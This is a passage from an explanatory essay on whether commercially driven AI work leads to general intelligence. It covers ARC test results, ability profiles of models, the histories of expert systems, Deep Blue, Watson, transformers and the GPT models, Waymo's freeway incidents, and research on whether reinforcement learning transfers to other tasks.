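| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The figures Faisal reports would make Gemini look half as capable as a person or nearly as capable, depending on the software. Preserving the model's reasoning between moves seems to make the comparison with people fairer, since people do not forget their thoughts after every move. The standard software is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms.

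Models took five years to reach roughly 85 per cent on the first ARC test, eleven months on the second and five months on the third. Scores fell back almost to zero with each new test, which supports the sceptic's warning that success on one test does not carry over to the next. But large neural networks with reinforcement learning eventually reached that level on all three. If the tests had required an ability that these methods could not produce, scores on at least one of them should have stayed low. ARC Prize plans a fourth test for early 2027, on tasks that require inventing new ideas rather than applying known ones.

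### The same score from different systems

Small specialised systems have also done respectably on these tests. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small neural network that learned only from the puzzles, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored only 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. A network with 76 million connections, tiny by current standards, later reached 35.69 per cent on the second test, but neither network can write a sentence.

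In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program they built without a neural network. It searches for the shortest program that explains the examples, and it solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a few thousandths of a cent each. They also adapted it to rediscover equations from physics and biology, so the approach is not limited to puzzles, but the program still contains only the knowledge they supplied.

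The likelihood ratio therefore depends on both the score and the system that earned it. General intelligence isn't needed to explain how a network trained only on grid puzzles solves grid puzzles. Astra's result is closer to the tenfold case in the illustration, because OpenAI built the model for a wide range of work and the hidden games were new to it. A ratio of ten is probably still too high, because ARC Prize had published sample games five months earlier, so OpenAI had time to train on similar ones, and all the games take place in small worlds with a definite way to win.

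The strongest contest entries fall between narrow and general methods, because they use a model with general abilities that a person has adapted to a particular test. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, started from a general-purpose language model that anyone can download and reached 87.22 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the agents tested guesses about the rules and kept files of what they had confirmed or ruled out. Frieder credits the results to many separate design and training choices rather than any one component.

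Robotics may offer another telling success. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report that Fable 5.2 controls robots better than earlier Claude models "even for robotics tasks on which it has never explicitly been trained". On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it beat most systems built specifically to control robots. A method that only reproduced practised skills would be unlikely to do that. But "explicitly" leaves some room for doubt, because a model's training data can include a great deal about robots even if no one trained it to move one.

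### The case against a single scale

Some critics think it is a mistake to ask how intelligent a machine is overall. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, compared the idea of a ladder of intelligence with the old belief that evolution ranks species from lower to higher. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and nobody can rank squirrels, parrots and octopuses by intelligence. Kelly thought human minds were specialised too, and that engineers could never build a general mind that outperformed specialised ones, because improving one dimension requires giving something up in another.

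That last claim now looks wrong, given the robot test. Fixed resources do force trade-offs, but a general-purpose model with far more training than a specialised system can outperform it at its own task. Kelly's claim about ranking does not depend on this one and holds up better.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that giving a system one score requires dividing all possible tasks into types, weighting each type and combining the results. One reasonable scheme might give a system 3.56 and another a very different number, and no fact makes either scheme correct. They think using people as the standard does not help much, because people cannot sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", mixing superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns not seen in people, sometimes within one subject.

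The ranking of GPT-6 Astra and the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 depends on which tasks count most. Astra leads on Epoch AI's overall scale, 166 to 164, but trails on software, 164 to 167, so someone who cares mostly about software could reasonably rank Fable 5.1 higher. The objection has less force when one system is better at everything. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-3 at practically any task, so it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Comparisons over a long period of progress can be sound even when the order of the current leading models is arbitrary.

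A system has general intelligence if it has no important gaps in the range of tasks that people can do, which does not require intelligence to fall on a single scale. Strange intelligence makes these gaps harder to predict from a machine's strengths, so testers have to check each ability separately.

### Ten abilities instead of one score

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) attempted such a check in *A Definition of AGI*. They defined AGI as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They assigned a maximum of 10 points to each of ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the most widely used account of how human test scores group together.

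| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

The totals suggest that models covered almost a third of the distance to AGI in two years, but this figure depends on adding the scores with equal weights. Multiplying the ten scores instead, on the grounds that a mind needs all of its parts, would give GPT-5 a zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total and compare a mind to an engine whose weakest component limits its power. They also note that strengths can hide weaknesses. A model given a whole project in a long prompt can appear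 to remember it, but it retains nothing once the prompt is gone.

Newer models would certainly do better on parts of this profile, since they have solved the reasoning puzzles that held GPT-5 back. The score for storing long-term memories is the most instructive for prediction. GPT-5 scored zero there despite a full 10 in mathematics, a gap that no general factor would lead anyone to expect.

Such a profile is very rare in people, but Henry Molaison had one. After brain surgery in 1953, he could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events, yet two years later he scored 112 on an IQ test, which is above average.

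## Which commercial AI products led to general models, and which did not?

The premise that profitable methods need not lead to general intelligence is about how later methods developed from earlier ones, which test scores do not measure. The history of commercial AI is long enough to check the premise against. Nobody has built a general intelligence, so this history can only show which products led to the general-purpose models of 2026. The sceptic's case would be much stronger if commercial products had contributed nothing even to those models.

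### Written rules and chess chips

The first commercially successful AI programs were expert systems, which many large companies bought in the 1980s. Programmers interviewed a specialist and wrote down what they learned as if-then rules, which another part of the program applied to each new case. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, used an expert system called XCON to check customers' orders. One rule might add a cable to any order that included a disk drive but no way to connect it. By 1986, XCON was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year.

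Expert systems made money but did not lead to general-purpose models. An expert system contained only the knowledge that people had written into it, so each new subject required more interviews with experts and more rules. The models of 2026 get their knowledge from data instead and use almost nothing from expert systems. Companies still use rule-based programs, for example to prepare tax returns.

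Deep Blue also contained a lot of hand-written knowledge. It chose its moves by game-tree search, which lists the program's possible moves, the opponent's replies, the program's replies to those, and so on, then scores the final positions. The search then works backwards from those scores, on the assumption that each side picks its best move. Suppose move A allows replies leading to scores of +3 or −5, and move B allows replies leading to +1 or 0. The opponent would choose −5 after A and 0 after B, so the program plays B.

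*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that the computer that played Kasparov in 1997 had 480 chess chips and averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the match. In three minutes it could examine every line of play about 12 moves deep, counting each side's moves separately, and it followed the most forcing lines further.

The scores came from about 8,000 patterns that the chips could recognise. To judge the rooks, for example, a chip scanned the board one column at a time. It checked whether an enemy pawn stood in the column, what blocked the way, how many rooks were there and how central the column was, then looked up a number for that combination in a table. According to slides for Hot Chips, a conference on chip design, one of the designers' aims was to put every scoring term from chess books on the chip. They set most of the numbers by hand. For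 one group of patterns, the pawns that shelter the king, they tried a program that learned the numbers by comparing moves. Its results showed that the values they had set by hand were consistently too low, so they raised them before the match.

That small experiment is the part of Deep Blue most like current methods. The engineers had built the patterns into the silicon, so the chips worked only for chess. Later game programs such as AlphaZero still searched ahead, but they learned from practice how to score positions. No general-purpose model derives from Deep Blue's scoring system.

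### Watson's fifty scorers

Watson had to handle almost any subject, so IBM could not write down everything the system needed to know. The team sampled 20,000 *Jeopardy!* clues and found 2,500 types of answer, from presidents to chess manoeuvres. Watson could look up the answer in a database for fewer than 2 per cent of clues. For the rest, it used a long pipeline of programs. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this pipeline with the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974".

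1. Watson analysed the grammar and identified what the clue asked for, in this case a man who received a pardon.
2. It searched its stored encyclopedias, news articles and other texts, and collected several hundred possible answers. Nixon was one, and Ford could easily be another.
3. Quick checks reduced these to about 100.
4. Watson searched again for each remaining candidate and found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974."
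5. More than 50 scoring programs then judged the evidence. One counted the words that the clue and the sentence shared, and another measured their longest matching stretches. Both gave Ford and Nixon nearly the same score. A third compared the grammar and favoured Nixon, because he was the one who received the pardon.
6. A formula learned from old questions with known answers combined the scores and estimated how likely each candidate was to be right. Watson pressed the buzzer only if the best estimate was high enough.

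Other scorers checked places and dates. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau. The date scorer ruled out Thoreau because he was born in 1817.

Ferrucci and his team thought this design was general. They tested it on questions from TREC, a series of contests in finding information in text, where the questions were simpler than *Jeopardy!* clues. In 2008 Watson's system got about 35 per cent of them right without changes. The team then spent a few weeks adding parts from two programs built for TREC and retraining the final formula, which raised the score above 60 per cent. The system's methods therefore worked beyond *Jeopardy!*, but people had to find and fit the extra parts. Ferrucci and colleagues also report that progress on *Jeopardy!* was slowing, because the remaining problems were either very hard or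 so specialised that solving one helped with few clues.

IBM advertised Watson for health care, finance and law the day after it won *Jeopardy!*. *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021) reports that David Ferrucci, who led Watson's development, warned colleagues that it was no all-purpose answer machine and might fail a reading test for seven-year-olds. IBM started with cancer. At the University of North Carolina, Watson matched mutations mentioned in research papers with patients' genes and sometimes found treatments that doctors might have missed, but IBM dropped the product in 2020. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent four years and $62 million on a system to recommend treatments, but Watson had trouble processing doctors' notes and lost access to patient data when the hospital changed its records software. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer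 as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reports that another product, Watson for Oncology, depended on recommendations entered by a couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital.

By 2021 IBM's Watson Health business had about $1 billion in annual revenue and no profit, according to Verdict. IBM had spent more than $4 billion buying companies for it. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the business's data and analytics to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for more than $1 billion, but kept the core Watson technology, according to Ridley (2022), *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*. Francisco Partners completed the deal that June and named the new company Merative, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Francisco Partners completes acquisition of IBM Watson Health's data, assets*.

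Watson is a weaker example for the sceptic than expert systems are, because the premise concerns profitable methods. Watson's quiz methods brought IBM much publicity but little profit in medicine, and few later systems used them. Many models in 2026 search for documents before answering, but systems built before Watson also did this, and a single network now reads the documents in place of Watson's 50 scorers. IBM itself has used the name watsonx since 2023 for products built around large language models.

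### Pictures, speech and video games

Neural networks were already in commercial use when Deep Blue won. In the 1990s, American banks used them to read the handwritten amounts on cheques. These were convolutional networks, which pass small pattern detectors across an image, so a network that has learned to detect a curved stroke in one corner can detect it anywhere. Gradient descent sets the detectors, so programmers don't have to write them by hand.

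In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a neural network much larger than earlier ones in ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs. The network's top five guesses missed the right label for about 15 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26 per cent for the next best entry. At about the same time, Google and Microsoft were replacing parts of their speech recognition software with neural networks. Companies then hired many of the researchers and paid for bigger networks.

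At least one invention from image recognition became part of language models. Networks with many layers were hard to train because the corrections passing back through them tended to fade or become garbled. In 2015 a team at Microsoft added a shortcut around each group of layers, so that the output is

y = x + f(x)

where x is what enters the group and f(x) is what the layers compute from it. The layers then only have to learn a change to x, and corrections can travel back along the shortcut. Every layer of the transformer, the design behind large language models, uses these shortcuts.

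The hardware came from video games. To draw a scene, a computer does the same simple arithmetic for millions of dots at once, so companies such as Nvidia built graphics chips with many small processors working in parallel. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying large tables of numbers, which can be divided up in much the same way. Nvidia made its chips easier to program for other uses in 2007, and Krizhevsky trained the 2012 network on two cards sold for games. *Accelerating Neural Transformer via an Average Attention Network* (2018) still trained a translation model on a single games card, the GeForce GTX 1080. The largest models now need thousands of specialised chips, many of them descended from graphics chips.

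Gamers paid for years of graphics chip development that AI researchers later used. The games themselves work by a different mechanism from language models, and better graphics would never have turned into intelligence. Deep Blue's chips were built for an AI problem but contributed less, because they could only play chess.

### A translation problem

Translation has been a commercial aim of AI since the 1950s, when programs looked up each word in a dictionary. Those programs contributed little to later work, and the ones that replaced them eventually learned from sentences paired with human translations. In 2016 Google began moving its translation service to a neural network with eight layers to read the original sentence and eight to write the translation. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which uses this network as one of its tests, notes that many industrial applications relied on neural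 translation.

Google's 2016 network was recurrent, meaning it processed a sentence one word at a time and updated a running summary. Information from early words could fade before the network used it. Each step also had to wait for the previous one, which wasted much of a graphics chip's ability to do many calculations at once.

Researchers already had a partial remedy, attention, which lets a network look back at particular words in the original instead of relying only on a summary. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced it for translation in university research in 2014. In *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015), attention improved English–German translation by 2.8 points on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human translation.

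*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which removed the recurrent part and relied on attention to connect the words. Most of the team worked at Google.

Attention is easiest to follow with an example. In "The cup hit the floor and it broke", the French word for "it" depends on whether the cup or the floor broke, because "cup" is feminine in French and "floor" is masculine. For every word, the network calculates three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query for "it" with the key of each word by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. A high total means that the other word is relevant to "it". The whole calculation is

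Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values for all the words, and QKᵀ contains every comparison between a query and a key. The number of entries in each key is d, and dividing by its square root stops the scores from becoming too extreme. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. With invented scores of 2 for "cup", 1 for "floor" and 0 for "broke", and ignoring the other words, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The new representation of "it" is then an average of the three values in those proportions, so it comes mostly from "cup".

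Training adjusts the numbers that produce the queries, keys and values until the translations improve, without anyone specifying which words belong together. The original transformer ran eight or sixteen of these attention calculations in parallel in each layer, and could process all the words of a training sentence at once.

| System | English–German (BLEU) | English–French (BLEU) | Computation to train for German |
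|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent network, 2016 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations |
| Best earlier group of networks | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, small version | 27.3 | 38.1 | 0.33 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, large version | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The gains in quality were modest, but the small transformer beat every published English–German system with a seventh of the training computation that Google's earlier network had needed. The reduction in computation mattered more in the long run because it let researchers train much larger networks.

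Vaswani and colleagues also trained a transformer to divide English sentences into grammatical phrases. They barely adjusted the design for the task, but it scored 91.3 out of 100, close to the 91.7 of the best specialised program trained on the same 40,000 sentences. They planned to try images, audio and video next.

### One objective in place of many

The 2017 transformer was still a narrow system, since each trained network translated between one pair of languages. Most language software of the time was also limited to one task. A company that wanted to sort reviews, answer questions and detect paraphrases would collect labelled examples, and often design a separate network, for each task.

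OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, replaced much of this work with one stage of general training. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, took the half of the transformer that writes text and trained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books. Its objective was to make this sum as large as possible:

L = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁)

Here uᵢ is a word or part of a word, and P is the probability the model gives it based on the k pieces of text before it. If the model gives the actual next word a probability of 0.5, that word adds −0.7 to the sum, and if it gives a probability of 0.01, the word adds −4.6. The next word is already in the book, so nobody has to label the data.

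GPT-1 still needed some training for each task. The team rewrote every task as a single piece of text, added one small output layer and trained the model briefly on labelled examples. It beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks, and most of those results came from systems designed for the specific task. It scored 86.5 per cent at choosing the right ending for a short story, against 77.6 per cent for the best earlier system. On a test of logical inference with only 2,490 training examples, it did worse than an earlier network, scoring 56 per cent against 61.7.

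GPT-2 dropped the separate training for each task. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) complained that existing systems were "narrow experts" and that nobody could keep building a new data set for every task. They reasoned that a task description is itself text, and that the web is full of tasks people have already done. One page they collected contained the sentence "I hate the word 'perfume'", followed by a remark that the word sounds better in French, as "parfum". A model has to learn a little French to predict such pages well.

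GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, about 13 times as many as GPT-1, and was trained on 8 million web documents. On a test of answering questions about a passage, it matched or beat three of four comparison systems without using the 127,000 training examples written for the test. It could also translate a little, though far worse than a dedicated system. Larger versions of the model did steadily better across several kinds of task.

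GPT-3, released in 2020, kept nearly the same design and objective as its predecessor but had 175 billion adjustable numbers. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI showed that it could often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to the network. OpenAI began selling access to it that year, and customers could use a single product to write advertisements, answer questions or produce simple computer code.

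In the 2011 argument over Watson, a commenter on *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* asked why IBM used hundreds of specialised procedures instead of one that could produce the others. The sceptics were right about Watson's methods. Training on a single objective, which replaced those methods, is the closest anyone has come to the general procedure the sceptics said was missing.

Much of the work that led to general models was commercial, but not all of it. Google developed the transformer while working on translation. Next-word prediction also has a business background. For its basic formula, Radford and colleagues cite a 1980 paper by Jelinek and Mercer, who were working on speech recognition at IBM and needed to know which words were likely to follow others. But OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory with the declared aim of general intelligence when it took the decisive step of training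 GPT-1, so sales were not the reason for that step. Google published a similar pretrained transformer, BERT, only four months later and was using it in its search engine by the end of 2019.

### Driverless cars

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, is hard to classify because its product is narrow but increasingly uses general methods. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that its cars give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo says that across 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warns that the company keeps changing its cars and software, so the older miles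 may not describe the current system. Remote staff also help cars that run into trouble.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near San Francisco. In a separate incident, another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but on 11 November California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered these trips in five of its 13 operating areas. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier pause. Waymo made corrections and returned to freeways from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones.

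A self-driving system can be much safer than people on average and still mishandle a situation that most drivers would understand at once. Construction zones are hard because each is laid out differently, and cones and workers override the usual markings. People handle them using general knowledge of what roadworks are for.

Waymo has tried to get some of that knowledge from general-purpose models. In 2024 its researchers described EMMA, an experimental system built on Google's Gemini that planned a car's path from camera images. EMMA could process only a few images at a time and not data from the cars' laser sensors. In late 2025 Waymo described a part of its driving software, trained with Gemini's help, that interprets rare scenes such as a vehicle on fire. It runs alongside faster networks specialised for driving, and Waymo has published little about how often the cars depend on it.

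Developers of driverless cars have mostly borrowed methods from general models. Waymo's engineers have adopted transformers and pretrained models, while very little in language models came from work on driverless cars. If a general-purpose model eventually drives better than Waymo's specialised software, the driving industry will have used general AI but contributed little to its development.

### Telling them apart beforehand

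The premise is true as worded. Expert systems were profitable but led to nothing close to a general model, so profit alone was not enough to make a method a step toward general AI. The same was true within the translation market, where customers wanted the same thing in the 1950s and in 2017, but only the later method became part of general models. The history does refute a stronger claim sometimes drawn from the premise, that commercial work has nothing to do with general AI.

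In hindsight, it is easy to overstate or understate how much commercial AI contributed to general models. Working backwards from the models of 2026 turns up only their ancestors, many of them commercial, while going through a list of old products turns up mostly dead ends. Nobody has made the real count, but invented figures show how both results can be correct. Suppose companies had sold 200 distinct AI methods by 2017, and five of the eight main ingredients of current models came from among them. More than 60 per cent of the ingredients would then be commercial, but only 2.5 per cent of the commercial methods would have become ingredients.

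Fame also distorts which cases people choose. They usually cite Deep Blue and Watson because IBM staged them for television and newspapers. IBM's speech research attracted much less attention but contributed more to later AI research.

Designers' claims of generality would not have reliably identified the products that led to general models, since Watson's designers made such a claim. It is more useful to ask what people had to change before a system could take on a new task.

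| System | What a new task required |
|---|---|
| Expert system | Interviews with a specialist and new rules |
| Deep Blue | New chips and new scoring patterns |
| Watson | New texts, some new programs and a retrained formula |
| Transformer, 2017 | New training examples |
| GPT-1 | A small extra layer and some labelled examples |
| GPT-3 | A prompt |

An observer at the time could have asked whether a system needed only new training data to take on a new task, and the answer would have counted against Deep Blue in 1997 and Watson in 2011. The question is less useful for predicting which methods will lead to general models. Support vector machines, which learn a boundary between two classes of examples, also needed only new training data. Companies used them widely in the 2000s, for instance to filter spam, but current language models use almost nothing from them. In 2011, most researchers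 would have considered them at least as promising as neural networks.

In 2018, even the people closest to the work were unsure which methods would lead to general models. The GPT-1 paper notes that researchers had tried to train a general model of language using next-word prediction, translation and judging whether passages fit together, and that each method did best on different tasks. Better evidence came in 2019, when larger versions of GPT-2 did better on several tasks that nobody had trained them to do. Watson and Deep Blue had never shown this kind of improvement. OpenAI acted on the evidence by building a model more than a hundred times as large.

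## Does training for tasks that pay produce abilities that carry over?

After pretraining a model, AI companies usually train it with reinforcement learning on chosen tasks, such as programming, mathematics and office work, many of which customers pay for. If the gains carry over to other tasks, a company that chooses tasks for their commercial value may get general ability as a by-product. Otherwise, it will end up with many separate skills, as the sceptic expects.

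### Learning programs and learned programs

People who call AI "just an algorithm" are often thinking of a finished program. In *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, Scott Alexander invents a formula for parole decisions that adds up numbers for the crime and the offender's age. No improvement would let this formula play chess, but people can run the learning program that produced it on another task.

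AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system of 2017, shows the difference well. Its learning program repeats four steps.

1. A neural network looks at a position and gives a probability p for each legal move, along with an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. A search follows the most promising moves further ahead and produces better probabilities, π.
3. The system plays whole games against itself using π, and records each result, z.
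4. Gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, where the sum covers all the legal moves. The network's estimates move towards the real results, and its first impressions of a position move towards what the search found.

Nothing in these steps is specific to Go. When DeepMind supplied the rules of chess instead, AlphaZero was outperforming Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, within four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. It reached a comparable level in shogi in about two hours.

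DeepMind used the same procedure to train AlphaZero on chess, shogi and Go, but it trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights. Each network could play only its own game, just as Deep Blue could play only chess, and gained nothing from the other networks' practice. AlphaZero is therefore not an example of transfer, though it is often cited as one.

In 2021, DeepMind tried to get a single learned program to carry its abilities over to new tasks. It put simulated players into 3D worlds with ramps, walls and movable objects, and trained them on about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. The players then handled games left out of their training, including hide-and-seek and capture the flag, often with a sensible strategy on the first attempt. Their abilities did carry over, but only to similar tasks, since every game used the same kind of world and the same simulated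 body.

Language models blur Alexander's distinction. GPT-3 was a learned program, but it could also learn from examples in its prompt. What it learned lasted only as long as the prompt. Still, a sceptic cannot dismiss a language model as merely a learned program, as one can a parole formula.

### What practice at mathematics does for other tasks

Mathematics is convenient for reinforcement learning because a computer can check the final answer. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to other tasks, using more than 20 published models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that did well at mathematics had not improved much on other tasks. The training method was the best predictor of whether a model's gains carried over.

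The team then ran a controlled experiment, training two copies of Alibaba's pretrained model Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics. They trained one copy to imitate solutions written by a larger model and the other by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer.

| Average score (%) | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
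| Science, medicine, coding and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions and everyday facts | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Both methods taught the model mathematics, but imitation made it much worse at holding a conversation and following instructions, while reinforcement learning made it slightly better. Huan and colleagues looked inside the models and found a likely reason, which is that reinforcement learning changes a model less than copying another model's wording does, because it strengthens answers the model already produces. The words it made more likely were mostly logical connectives such as "but" and "so".

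The middle row of the table overstates the gains from both methods. Much of the rise comes from one planning test, on which the original model scored 10.7 per cent and both trained copies scored above 65. A jump that large may mean the original model often failed to give its answer in the required form. Without that test, reinforcement learning still added about 10 points on science, medicine and coding, while imitation added about one.

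*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) suggests that such gains may be mostly recovered ability. In its experiments, models lost some of their wider reasoning ability during long imitation training, and reinforcement learning mainly restored it. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between finished commercial models, which have usually had both kinds of training. But recovery cannot explain the controlled result, because that copy went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no imitation training in between.

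Two experiments tested training on paid work more directly. Surge AI, which sells training data, built a simulated customer-support firm with 23 software tools and more than 2,500 records. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) reports that one round of training there raised the score of a large Chinese model, GLM 4.6, from 25 to 37 per cent on new tasks in the same firm. The model also gained 4.5 to 7.4 per cent on three outside tests of software tool use, one of them set in a shop. *AgentMercury* (2026) trained small Qwen models on computer-generated business tasks, and the smaller of two models improved in seven of eight areas of business that the training had not covered. These gains are on tasks close to the ones used in training, and Surge AI has an interest in showing that its product works. Still, they are what we would expect if paid work taught some general habits, such as checking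 a record before changing it.

Abilities also transfer more readily in some directions than in others. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a small Qwen model gained about 20 points on a standard mathematics test whether it was trained on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Its scores on logic and puzzles barely moved unless it was trained on those. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to pick the best of several answers, and found that training on mathematics helped with code more than training on code helped with mathematics.

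The same pattern appears between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones such as advice or essays. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training on ordinary chat, scored by a second model that predicts people's preferences, improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Rewarding only checkable answers improved performance on open-ended tasks much less. Companies that train mainly on tasks a computer can mark should therefore expect weaker gains in judgement and writing.

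The model may have already learned the mathematics in pretraining, and almost any practice at answering carefully may have brought it out. This is a simpler explanation for the 20-point gain than that puzzles taught the model so much mathematics, which would be odd.

### New ability or better use of old ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this explanation by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

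1 − (1 − p)^k

An invented example with two problems shows what the measure can reveal.

| | Pretrained model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, chance per attempt | 2% | 60% |
| Problem B, chance per attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average with one attempt | 2% | 30% |
| Average with 256 attempts | 99% | 50% |

The trained model scores fifteen times higher on a normal test, yet it can solve fewer problems. Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

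Some of those late successes could have been lucky guesses, so the team read the answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that the pretrained model had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one answer contained valid reasoning. Programming problems give stronger evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

Newer studies mostly agree. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models with their starting versions, which could all already reason at length. Problems that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 points to its score. At first, 144 physics problems appeared to be of this kind, but only about five still did after Yang repeated the attempts or read the answers. When the limit on answer length was tight, most of the change in score came from whether models finished within it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement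 Learning?* (2026) found 29 problems that a small model got right only after training, but the untrained model solved them all when given up to 64 attempts at each.

The changes can also be small. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a pretrained model wrote solutions to 120 hard competition problems, but a trained version replaced its next word wherever the two models' top choices differed. These replacements made up about 4 per cent of the text and recovered 90 per cent of the benefit of training. Forcing the pretrained model to begin with "Alright" was enough to recover 35 per cent. However, a few words can redirect the rest of a solution, and the solutions became nearly twice as long, so a small change in wording may still change the reasoning substantially.

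These results seem to conflict with AlphaZero, which learned all its strategy through reinforcement learning. The difference may be how often each system is rewarded. In chess, even a weak player wins about half its games against itself, so it always has successes to learn from. A language model that never solves a problem gets no reward for it, so training has no successful attempts to reinforce.

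*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can help a model solve problems it almost never solved before by making it more reliable at each step. Suppose, with invented figures, that a problem needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its success rate on each step to 95 per cent, it will solve the long problem more than a third of the time. It makes more sense to call this a new ability than better use of an old one. Although the model could already take every step, we wouldn't say that a person who succeeds once in a million attempts knows how to solve the problem.

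In an experiment with an artificial language, a model built new procedures of this kind. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model on rules for shortening strings of letters. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another might turn "bc" into "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". They then gave the model problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for the space allowed, and rewarded it only for reaching the right final letter.

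The model first became more reliable at single steps. Later it learned to combine several steps into one, as human experts do, going straight from "bae" to "a", and it reused these shortcuts on new problems. The pretrained model had solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the trained one could solve such problems within 16 attempts. The result was similar for a real language model that simplified logic circuits. Much of the difficulty came from the space limit, so the model was learning to work efficiently more than discovering a new kind of mathematics.

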